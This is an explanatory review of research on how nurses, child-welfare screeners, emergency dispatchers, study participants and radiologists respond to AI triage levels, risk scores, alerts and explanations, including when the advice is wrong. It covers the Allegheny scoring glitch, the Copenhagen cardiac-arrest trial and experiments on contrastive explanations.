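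The nurses who agreed less with the tool would have scored higher if they had accepted every recommendation. But the scores depend on outcomes that the tool was trained to predict, while nurses using the index are also supposed to consider other things. If a nurse assigns level 2 to a patient in agony from a kidney stone, and the patient goes home that evening, the choice may be scored as a mistake, even though few people would want that patient to wait.

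Most hospitals using the tool also let nurses move a patient only one level up or down from its recommendation, Hinson told Brooks. If the tool recommends level 4 for a patient who belongs at level 2, the nurse can move the patient only to level 3. Hinson was speaking of hospitals in general, but Levin and colleagues describe the nurses in the three departments as free to depart from the recommendation.

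The company's white paper, *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED*, treats agreement as a sign of success and advises hospitals to share agreement rates with nursing leaders to show improvement. It also reports that different nurses' levels for the same patient matched 70 to 85% of the time with the tool, compared with less than 60% in an international study of the index. Some of that consistency may be real progress, but the levels also match when two nurses accept the same wrong level from the tool.

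### What the written reasons contributed

The study can't show whether the written reasons had any effect, because no group of nurses saw the recommended levels without them. The reasons were also introduced together with the question about agreement and whatever training the departments gave. Systems that show only a score, such as those used in ambulance dispatch and child welfare, aren't a suitable comparison because they differ from TriageGO in almost every other way.

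An experiment could randomly assign shifts to show nurses the triage level alone or with reasons. The researchers would have to count separately how often nurses accepted right and wrong recommendations. Overall accuracy could rise even if the reasons made nurses accept more of both, as long as the tool was better than the average nurse.

Other things may have done more to win nurses over. Levin told Fierce Healthcare (*Johns Hopkins' electronic triage tool boosts ER efficiency, saves bed hours*) that getting nurses on board required pointing out the weaknesses of the old index. The white paper recommends continuing to answer staff questions after launch, including why the tool recommended a certain level, so the brief notes apparently don't always explain enough.

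At UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, one patient's outcome won nurses over to a different triage tool, KATE AI. In the first weeks, a nurse disagreed with the tool about how ill a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. The nurses were "definitely sold at that point", a manager told TechTarget in *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*. Outcomes are better evidence than a fluent explanation, but one memorable case is a poor sample. When a nurse rightly overrules a tool that rated a patient as too urgent, nothing dramatic happens, so the story is unlikely to spread. Hinson recommends regularly telling nurses what happened to their patients, which would let them learn from both kinds of case.

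### Two patients at the same level

TriageGO explains each patient's level separately, so its reasons may not show a nurse why patient A goes ahead of patient B. In ACEP Now, Hinson and Levin describe a healthy 20-year-old and a 70-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure, who both have chest pain and similar vital signs. Under the old index, both go to level 3 and wait with the same priority. TriageGO's developers wanted to separate such patients, and the share of visits at level 3 fell in the three departments. But two visits picked at random from the period after the change would still both be at level 3 about 16 times in 100, down from 24. The recommended level doesn't order these pairs, so their order has to depend on something else, such as who arrived first.

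Written reasons can also fail to explain why two patients were given different levels. Suppose patient A has a 13% risk of needing critical care and a 30% chance of admission, while patient B has 11% and 90%. If the cutoff for critical care risk is 12% and both have low surgical risk, A is placed at level 2 and B at level 3. An explanation of A's level would give the causes of A's risk, but B might share most of them. A was placed higher because the cutoff happened to fall within the two-point gap between their critical care risks. A nurse who knew this would have good reason to look at both patients again.

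The tool's own calculations could support a better answer. Shapley values for the same predicted risk start from the same average, so subtracting one patient's values from another's shows what accounts for the difference between their risks. The earlier patient had a 20% risk, made up of the 4% average, 10 points for oxygen and 6 for pulse. Suppose another patient has a 15% risk, made up of the same average, 2 points for oxygen and 9 for pulse. Both risks are above the cutoff, so both patients might be at level 2. Subtraction shows that oxygen adds 8 points more for the first patient and pulse adds 3 fewer, which makes the first patient's risk 5 points higher.

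This would give the nurse a contrastive explanation that includes the point in the other patient's favour. But it would explain only the difference in predicted risk, and the patient more likely to need intensive care tonight isn't always the one who most needs a doctor in the next ten minutes.

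## Scores and alerts shown without reasons

Two public services have used systems that gave operators no reasons, not even brief notes like TriageGO's. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers see a risk score for families reported to the county's hotline. In Copenhagen, emergency dispatchers saw an alert when software listening to a call suspected a cardiac arrest. Most of the evidence dates from 2016 to 2019, so it covers older models and operators who had only recently started using them.

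### The Allegheny score

Workers at the hotline decide whether to send an investigator to a family. State law requires an investigation for some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, and the workers choose among the rest. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the county investigated about 45% of these discretionary calls both before and after it introduced the score, probably because it investigates as many as its staff can handle. Workers judge one call at a time, but with a fixed capacity they are in effect choosing the highest-priority calls from a list.

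The first version of the tool, launched in August 2016, used two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The other predicted whether the child would be in foster care within two years if it did. The tool converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20 and showed workers only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. Workers couldn't tell whether a 17 meant that a child was likely to go into foster care or only that someone was likely to report a child again. The county later dropped the model for repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

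When the foster-care score reached 18, the tool added the label "mandatory screen-in", but workers could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which a caseworker gathered information and recommended whether to investigate before running the tool to get a score. A supervisor then saw the report and the score together and made the final decision.

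### A period of wrong scores

For some time after the launch, a glitch made database queries wrongly return zeros, so the models could score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those workers had seen up to December 2017. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

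| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Calls shown as mandatory only because of an error | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Other calls shown a score of 11–15 | about 30% |

Workers therefore followed wrong labels only modestly less often than right ones. They rejected 43% of the wrong labels, so more than half still led to an investigation. The rejection rate for right labels was somewhat under 34%, because the 66% in the first row includes both right and wrong labels. Below the highest scores, workers showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

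The hotline workers did much better when a score was too low. Calls that should have carried the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated calls with a shown score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so it couldn't have swayed them, but they may have read the same family records as the hotline workers.

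A worker who ignored the score and relied on the records would produce much the same pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that workers did use the tool, because the share of calls deserving the mandatory label that were investigated rose from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived. But if the label caused that rise, workers should have investigated fewer of the calls whose label the glitch had hidden, and they didn't. The tool's arrival may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general, or the most badly scored calls may have been too few to show a difference.

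A "wrong" score here also means one that differs from what the same model would have produced with correct data. Someone with the original records open is well placed to notice that kind of error, but the comparison can't detect a model that uses correct data badly. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the research group's account of the study by Cheng and colleagues, describes a worker who dismissed a parent's ten-year-old prison record as no longer relevant. If the model had weighted that record heavily, the glitch study's method would classify the score as correct and the worker's resistance as a mistake.

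*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a reworked version of the study under the same main title, repeated the analysis with regressions. Workers again followed miscalculated scores less often and avoided errors of omission when scores were too low. They were most prone to follow wrong scores on calls that needed a supervisor's approval to close, where the county had made disagreement harder, and the automation bias there was slight.

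### What the workers could check

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute workers' ability to catch errors mainly to information from outside the tool. Workers had heard the allegation, which could reveal a danger that no record contained, and they could open the family's records, which still showed the correct history while the model was receiving zeros. They also knew how to read those records because they had done the job before there was a score. The researchers question whether people hired after August 2016, who have never worked at the hotline without the tool, would do as well.

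A randomized trial of a similar tool in Colorado provides stronger evidence that a score shown without reasons can help people who have other information. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met to decide which families to investigate, and they could see a score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen half or so of the households. The score summarized past records and left out the current allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Workers knew what data went into the score and what it predicted, but they got no explanation of why a particular child's score was high.

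Children in households with a visible score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Yet the teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score freed them from searching old files and led them to discuss what had changed in the family. Measuring only compliance would have shown very little effect from the score.

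Grimon and Mills also suggest that the teams could consider whether another investigation would do any good, while the model predicted only how likely a child was to end up in foster care. A family that the county has already visited five times may have a very high score and little to gain from a sixth visit. Overruling the score in such a case doesn't mean that the prediction was wrong.

In a review of research on scoring tools, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports interviews in which the county's screeners didn't know which data the score used or how much weight each item had. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to find out, in effect doing a counterfactual test by hand. They also drew some inaccurate conclusions about how it worked.

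People who disagree with an unexplained score may also come up with their own explanation for the disagreement. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers ignored middling scores and noticed very high and very low ones. When a score conflicted with their decision, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their minds. That criticism is fair when a model can't take account of the current allegation. But caseworkers can make the same criticism when the score is right, so it doesn't help them decide which scores to reject.

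### Overrides and race

Freedom to overrule a score can introduce bias if workers use it more readily for some families than for others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. Cheng and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in Allegheny and reported the opposite, that workers had narrowed a racial gap in the tool's scores. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, recalculated the results:

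| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Hypothetical policy of following every high score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap is larger under the hypothetical policy partly because that policy would investigate more children of both races. But the ratio is also higher, with Black children 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated under the policy, compared with 1.16 times under the workers. The first two rows are almost identical, so the workers seem to have kept the tool from widening the gap, but not to have used it to narrow the gap. Fogliato and colleagues also found that disparities did not change when the tool was introduced.

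The county's review is more favourable to the tool. It cites a study using later data, in which the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. Two of that study's three authors helped develop the tool. The studies also cover different periods and use different comparison groups, so both findings could be right.

A smaller gap doesn't show that workers overruled the right scores. With the original data, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, workers using the tool were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also object to the measure, because investigating a family can affect whether the child goes into foster care, and workers aren't trying to predict foster care.

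The county has since changed the tool, with a second version dating from December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). By April 2024, according to the county's review, workers saw a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number for scores of 18 to 20 if any child in the household was under 16. They saw a "low-risk protocol" label for scores of 1 to 12 if every child was at least seven. The software filled in the matching decision by default, and supervisors regularly overrode it. For these calls, workers now see less information than a score gives, and those who disagree have to undo a decision already on the screen. The county was planning better training, feedback on overrides and perhaps separate scores for different outcomes. Separate scores would at least show what kind of risk a family faced. The department's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents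 the tool as still in use.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Fewer than 1% of calls to Copenhagen's emergency line concern a cardiac arrest, and a patient who goes 15 minutes without chest compressions is unlikely to survive, according to *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on explanations in medical AI. The dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from what the caller says, then talk the caller through the compressions.

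*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of software that analyzed the audio of each call and recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. Once the probability passed a threshold, the software could put an alert on the dispatcher's screen. The alert read "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to a copy of the trial's registration from Veeva. It was a yes-or-no classification of the call the dispatcher was already handling, so it didn't rank that call against others. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had instructions to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

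Over 16 months the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were confirmed arrests that had begun before an ambulance crew arrived. It found more of them than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms:

| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly left alone | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

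The difference of 2.2 points in the second row matters because arrests are so rare that false alarms outnumbered real ones by more than four to one.

The trial randomly assigned 5,242 calls in which the software detected a possible arrest. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 of them but not in the other 2,661. After the researchers excluded calls without a confirmed arrest and some others, such as repeat calls about the same patient, 318 calls with alerts and 336 without remained. Dispatchers recognised 296 of the arrests with alerts (93.1%) and 304 of those without (90.5%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

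The difference of 2.6 points has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the alerts could have helped dispatchers recognise most of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, or none of them. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of ten points, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of arrests unaided, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The 90.5% is higher than the 77.5% in the table because the trial covered only arrests that the software had also detected, which were probably easier to recognise.

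The timing is better evidence that dispatchers made little use of the alerts. Dispatchers who were shown the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared. Those who weren't shown it averaged 22 seconds from when it would have appeared. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes from the start of the call.

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also call for greater confidence in the software and fewer false alarms. They suggest that dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would have reduced the difference between the groups. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, thinks the lack of explanations could have played an essential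 role in the dispatchers' noncompliance, but points out that nobody has studied the reasons for it.

The researchers removed false alerts from the main comparison, so it measured whether dispatchers accepted correct advice and did not measure whether they caught errors. The excluded calls could have helped show whether dispatchers relied too much on the alerts. Across both groups there were 4,283 false alarms, and dispatchers sent less than the full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 of them. It would be overreliance if dispatchers sent the full response to more of these calls when they could see the alert, but Blomberg and colleagues give only the combined total for the two groups.

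If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, about 28 for each extra arrest. Emergency dispatches would have risen by 2.7%. An ambulance service might well accept that increase, but a dispatcher who has just seen several false alarms in a row has an understandable reason to discount the next alert.

Later research has added little. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from 2026, includes only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response. Corti, which supplies the software, says it has moved from a research study to front-line use in Copenhagen, but the company's own account can't replace a second trial.

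### Why the two systems differed

The Allegheny hotline workers had information that the model didn't have, and they had time to read records and form a view before they ran the tool. The Copenhagen dispatcher heard the same conversation that the software analyzed, and Hildt reports that they missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer. A dispatcher who doubted an alert had no records to check and could only ask the caller another question, while the patient went without chest compressions.

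Disagreeing was also harder in Allegheny than in Copenhagen. An Allegheny worker who rejected a mandatory label had to persuade a supervisor, and according to the county's review, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. A Copenhagen dispatcher could ignore an alert by doing nothing. Ignoring a correct alert could be disastrous for the patient, but most alerts were false, so ignoring one usually did no harm.

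People can therefore catch errors without explanations, at least when they have separate evidence and the time and skill to use it. The Allegheny results can't show how much each of these contributed, and Copenhagen differed in too many ways to serve as a comparison. Neither study compared people who were given reasons with people who weren't, since Allegheny's workers all saw bare scores and Copenhagen's dispatchers saw either a bare alert or nothing.

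De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing reasons during the glitch could have helped workers spot the bad data, or could have led them to trust the summary and stop opening the records. Much would have depended on which reasons the tool displayed. If the glitch had turned four earlier reports about a family into zero, the words "no earlier reports" would have exposed the error to anyone who had the file open. But a one-sided explanation might list only the factors that raised the family's risk score. Because a zero lowers the score, the worker would then have seen a sensible list of reasons that left out the mistake.

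A Copenhagen alert could have shown the caller's words that triggered it, so that the dispatcher could ask about them. But the dispatcher would then have had more to read during a call in which the software was only about 20 seconds ahead.

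## A 628-person experiment on contrastive explanations

Nobody tested what effect giving reasons would have had at the Allegheny hotline or in Copenhagen. In an online experiment, Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned people to see one-sided explanations, contrastive explanations or no AI advice, then tested how well each group made decisions without the AI.

Participants chose the best exercise for fictional people from a list of seven, which included boxing, swimming and pilates. For example, Natalie is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor and group activities. The AI recommended one exercise for each person. The model behind it ranks all seven, but the evidence is only about single recommendations. The participants were American adults recruited through Prolific, a site for paid studies, and were not fitness professionals.

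### Predicting the best answer and the likely mistake

The system worked in four steps. First, it scored each exercise with a weighted sum, as in the earlier example of two patients. The features were whether the exercise was too hard or too easy for the person, how well it served each of their goals, and whether it suited their preferences for indoor or group activities. The weights were fitted to the choices of an expert in human movement, who picked the best and second-best exercises for 12 invented people. These choices gave 322 comparisons between pairs of exercises. When tested on people left out of the fitting, the model ordered pairs as the expert did 86% of the time.

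Second, the system predicted what a typical person would choose. Twenty untrained people had each picked exercises for five characters, and the researchers fitted a second set of weights to those 100 choices. This model was much less accurate, ordering pairs correctly 69% of the time. The foil was the most likely wrong answer, meaning the exercise this model scored highest after excluding the expert model's choice. Many existing methods use the AI's own second choice instead, which would have given a different foil in about 37% of cases.

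Third, the system applied the expert's weights to both exercises' scores and subtracted the foil's from those of the recommended exercise. For Natalie it recommended pilates, and the foil was resistance training, which is better for building muscle but worse for flexibility.

Finally, the language model GPT-4 wrote up the differences. Its instructions were to acknowledge any advantages of the foil first, then give a bullet point for each advantage of the recommended exercise. It also added general knowledge, for example that pilates lengthens muscles. One of the researchers checked the explanations and found that GPT-4 sometimes confused indoor and outdoor preferences but made no other major errors.

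### Five groups

- **No AI:** participants chose without advice.
- **One-sided explanation:** they saw the AI's choice and the reasons for it.
- **Predicted foil:** they saw the AI's choice next to the one that "many people" would make, with an explanation of the differences.
- **Random foil:** the screen looked the same, but the system picked the foil at random from the other six exercises.
- **Own choice as foil:** they chose first, and the AI then compared its choice with theirs. If the two matched, they saw a one-sided explanation.

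Each participant completed five tasks without AI, then 14 under their group's conditions, then five more without AI. The AI was right on ten of the 14. The researchers recruited 800 people and kept 628, excluding those who answered suspiciously fast or very slowly. In the AI groups, they also excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise. This second rule could make the AI groups look better relative to the no-AI group, but it applied equally to every kind of explanation.

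The table shows the main results. The later scores are adjusted for how well people did at the start, and the group sizes are calculated from the paper's test statistics. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Group | People | Correct later, without AI | d compared with no AI | Wrong advice followed |
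|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 87 | 32% | – | – |
| One-sided explanation | 138 | 39% | 0.30 | 58% |
| Predicted foil | 125 | 47% | 0.65 | 58% |
| Random foil | 146 | 41% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Own choice as foil | 132 | 43% | 0.47 | 59% |

### What participants learned

People who saw a predicted foil later did better when working without AI than people who saw one-sided explanations (d = 0.35, 95% CI 0.11 to 0.60). On a five-question test, this is the difference between about 2.4 and 2.0 correct answers. All three contrastive groups did significantly better than the no-AI group, but the one-sided group did not.

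The extra learning came without a significant loss of accuracy while the AI was present. Participants got 56% of the 14 tasks right with a predicted foil, 57% with their own choice as the foil and 58% with one-sided explanations, compared with 31% without AI. The interval for the difference between predicted foils and one-sided explanations is −0.39 to 0.10, so a modest loss is possible.

It is less clear that predicting the foil mattered, since the predicted foil's advantage over a random one was only marginally significant (d = 0.26, p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the random foils were often reasonable choices too, since most exercises meet at least some of a person's needs. Participants shown a random foil also read that many people would choose that exercise, even though few might, which could have taught them something false.

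The contrastive and one-sided explanations differed in what they were based on, as well as in whether they made a comparison. For contrastive explanations, GPT-4 received the differences calculated from the expert's weights. For one-sided explanations, it received only the recommended exercise and a general list of what experts consider, and had to supply the reasons itself. This difference in inputs probably wasn't the main cause of the gap between the two groups' later scores, because the random-foil group also got reasons based on the expert's weights and scored only two points above the one-sided group.

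When participants' own choices served as the foil, their later scores weren't significantly different from those of the predicted-foil group or the one-sided group. A participant's own choice should be the ideal foil, because it is what that person actually had in mind. One possible reason for the result is that participants who already agreed with the AI saw no contrast.

### When the AI was wrong

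On the four tasks where the AI gave wrong advice, participants with AI chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI. Participants followed the wrong advice 54% to 59% of the time, with no significant difference between the kinds of explanation. These rates overstate the AI's influence, because its wrong suggestion was always the exercise that the model of typical people scored highest, and many participants would have chosen it anyway. The drop from 29% to 14% is a better measure of the harm.

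Participants' overall accuracy of 56% implies that they also rejected about 27% of the AI's correct suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would have given them 71% accuracy. As in the invented triage example, overruling the AI helps only if people can tell which suggestions are wrong, and these participants mostly couldn't.

The contrastive explanations gave participants little help. When the AI was wrong, the predicted foil, which was the typical person's next most likely choice, was wrong too. Participants read a comparison of two wrong answers and had to look for the right one among the other five exercises. Those who rejected the AI's suggestion were more likely to choose the foil, which was never right, if they had seen it on screen.

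These explanations were also unfaithful, although the facts they gave about the exercises were true. The wrong suggestions came from the weights for typical people, but the reasons came from the expert's weights. An operator could have checked every fact and still followed the wrong advice.

Buçinca and colleagues say that future experiments should test a foil that is better than the AI's choice. Comparing two patients would do this whenever the AI wrongly puts A before B, because the foil, B before A, is then the correct order. The nurse would see the correct order on the screen, which might make the mistake easier to catch. But an explanation written to justify A's place could also lead the nurse to drop a correct objection.

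The group that chose first showed a hint of this. Earlier studies found that people who commit to an answer before seeing one-sided AI advice follow wrong advice less often, but this group followed wrong advice as often as the others did. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that explanations aimed at a participant's own choice were more persuasive.

The learning results also don't show whether people could catch the AI's errors, because the final five tasks included no AI advice. Better skills may eventually help people notice an AI's mistakes, as Buçinca and colleagues hope. But even the best group was right only 47% of the time without help, which is a weak basis for overruling an AI that is right 71% of the time.

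### Competence and autonomy

Participants also rated their experience on five-point scales. The groups that saw advice before choosing felt more competent than the no-AI group and the group that chose first. People who saw a predicted or random foil felt more autonomous than those who saw a one-sided explanation or had their own choice criticised, and about as autonomous as people with no AI. These effects were small. The reported statistics imply that group assignment accounted for about 4% of the variation in competence and 5% in autonomy.

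Feeling competent did not correlate with actual learning. Participants who felt more autonomous followed less wrong advice but were also less accurate overall (r = −0.15 for both). Those who trusted the AI more and felt closer to its reasoning followed more wrong advice and were more accurate. We would expect this pattern if some people accepted more advice than others, whether it was right or wrong.

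### Learning from explanations in other studies

An earlier study, Gajos and Mamykina's *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), found that contrast alone isn't enough to teach people. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. The AI's explanations were contrastive, and its recommendations were always right. Participants who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but learned nothing measurable, whether they saw them before or after making their own choice. Participants who saw only the explanation made better decisions and also learned, and a second experiment with 300 people repeated this result.

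Ordering two patients is more like choosing between two meals than choosing among seven exercises. Gajos and Mamykina think people who already have an answer don't need to think about the explanation. A nurse looking at a finished list also already has an answer, so the learning in the exercise experiment may not carry over to triage.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) adapted the predicted foil for a tutoring chatbot and tested it on 85 people. Its advantage over a standard chatbot was not significant when students were learning a concept (d = 0.32) and only marginally significant when they were solving a puzzle (d = 0.74, p = 0.08). Step-by-step hints worked better on the puzzle (d = 1.14). The contrastive chatbot offered about 2.5 quizzes per task on its counterarguments, but students answered fewer than one on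 average. With about 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

Buçinca and colleagues tested learning only minutes after the AI advice, so they don't know how long the learning lasts. Studies of other kinds of AI help give mixed results. In Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, talking with an AI improved people's judgments of news items by 21% at the time, but their ability to judge new items on their own later fell by 15.3%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, but those people may already have been keener learners.

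People may also learn less from faulty explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations to predict an AI's decisions, with feedback after each of 20 practice rounds. The group whose explanations were all correct clearly did better than chance during practice, but no other group did, including one with 85% correct explanations.

### Whether people prefer contrasts

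People don't generally prefer contrastive explanations or feel that they understand them best. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, report a survey of 698 people, each of whom imagined being the subject of an AI decision, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. They ranked six styles of explanation:

- a complete list of causes
- a change that would have altered the outcome
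- a contrast with someone who had the opposite outcome
- a contrast with their own earlier situation
- a brief comparison with a similar person who had the same outcome
- a detailed version of that comparison

Overall, participants felt that the complete list helped them understand the decision best, and it also came first for usefulness, trust and general preference. However, they found it harder to pick out the important information in it.

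The rankings varied with the situation. For the refused loan, people preferred to hear what would have changed the decision or how they differed from someone who got a loan. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a contrast with an earlier journey did about as well as the complete list. Some participants disliked being compared with other people at all. (A nurse comparing two patients wouldn't have that objection, since neither patient is the nurse.)

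These results don't contradict those of Buçinca and colleagues, because the survey measured how well people thought they understood and the experiment measured what they could do afterwards. Neither shows whether an operator would catch a wrong ordering. People checking an AI's work may like a complete list partly because they reasonably worry about what a shorter explanation left out.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found a similar mismatch between the explanations people preferred and the ones that led to more trust. Its 104 participants read about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. They preferred contrastive explanations in two of six scenarios and full ones in another two, with no clear preference in the rest. But those who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who received full ones. Neither kind led to more trust than no explanation.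 The systems in these scenarios were meant to be trustworthy, so the study couldn't show whether contrastive explanations also increase trust in bad decisions.

One unpopular contrast explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. The explanation left out that the pancake had to be ready, because that was true either way. Someone who wondered why the robot had flipped the pancake at all would not have found the answer there.

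### Choosing the foil for two patients

Guessing which alternative someone has in mind is hard even in simple stories. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) gave people 15 short scenarios, such as one in which Sally opens a window, and asked what someone meant by asking why it happened. The answers most closely matched what other participants thought could have happened instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the most common human answer in 10 of the 15 scenarios, and an older Llama model did so in 12. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the alternative they have in mind when they ask a chatbot why something happened.

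A predicted foil has another limitation in triage. The exercise system relied on the assumption that experts and ordinary people consider the same features but weight them differently. A nurse might want B to go first because B looks grey and sweaty, and a model with no record of B's appearance can't predict that objection, whatever weights it uses. With a ranked list, the nurse could select B and ask why A is ahead. That would show which patient to compare with A, but not what the nurse had noticed.

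As an illustration, Natalie's explanation could be rewritten as a reason for placing exercise A, pilates, above exercise B, resistance training:

> A ranks above B. B would build more muscle, but A would do more for flexibility, and Natalie wants both.

For the two patients in the earlier weighted-sum example, an invented explanation in the same style would be:

> Patient A goes before patient B. B is older and has lower blood pressure, but A's heart tracing is more worrying.

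Under the experiment's instructions, GPT-4 would then add a bullet point about A's heart tracing but none about B's age or blood pressure, so the nurse would get less detail about the points in B's favour.

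## Doctors given wrong advice, with and without explanations

The people in the exercise experiment had no professional training, and wrong advice roughly halved their chance of choosing correctly. Doctors know far more about their own tasks and might resist wrong advice better. Researchers have tested this with diagnoses and scans, one patient at a time, and none of the experiments below asked doctors to rank patients.

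### Mammograms with wrong categories

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of what a breast image shows. The category helps doctors decide what to do next but isn't a diagnosis, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. That makes it closer to a triage level than most of the other judgments in this section.

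Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The last column below combines the results for those 40.

| Readers | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Correct overall, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
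| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 28 of the 40 right. The two less experienced groups did worse than that, because they rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected few of the wrong ones. Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, did only slightly better than copying would have.

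The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly by themselves. Their unaided accuracy was probably below the 80% they reached with right suggestions. If so, the wrong suggestions lowered the least experienced readers' accuracy by somewhat less than the 60-point difference between the first two columns.

The software also showed its results as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image that the radiologists could switch off. So they had a kind of explanation available when they followed wrong suggestions, but the experiment had no comparison group without one.

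Wrong advice can also lead doctors to look less. A 2026 study recorded where radiologists looked as they read mammograms with AI prompts. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the typical reader's sensitivity, or share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers also looked at those images less. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that false alarms did much less harm. Missed cancers are errors of omission, which a low place in a ranked list could also cause.

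### How much experience helps

In the mammography experiment, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. The least experienced were more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram too high.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper difference, and it did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI wrongly marked one, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group seems to have had only three readers, so one unusually careful person could have made much of the difference.

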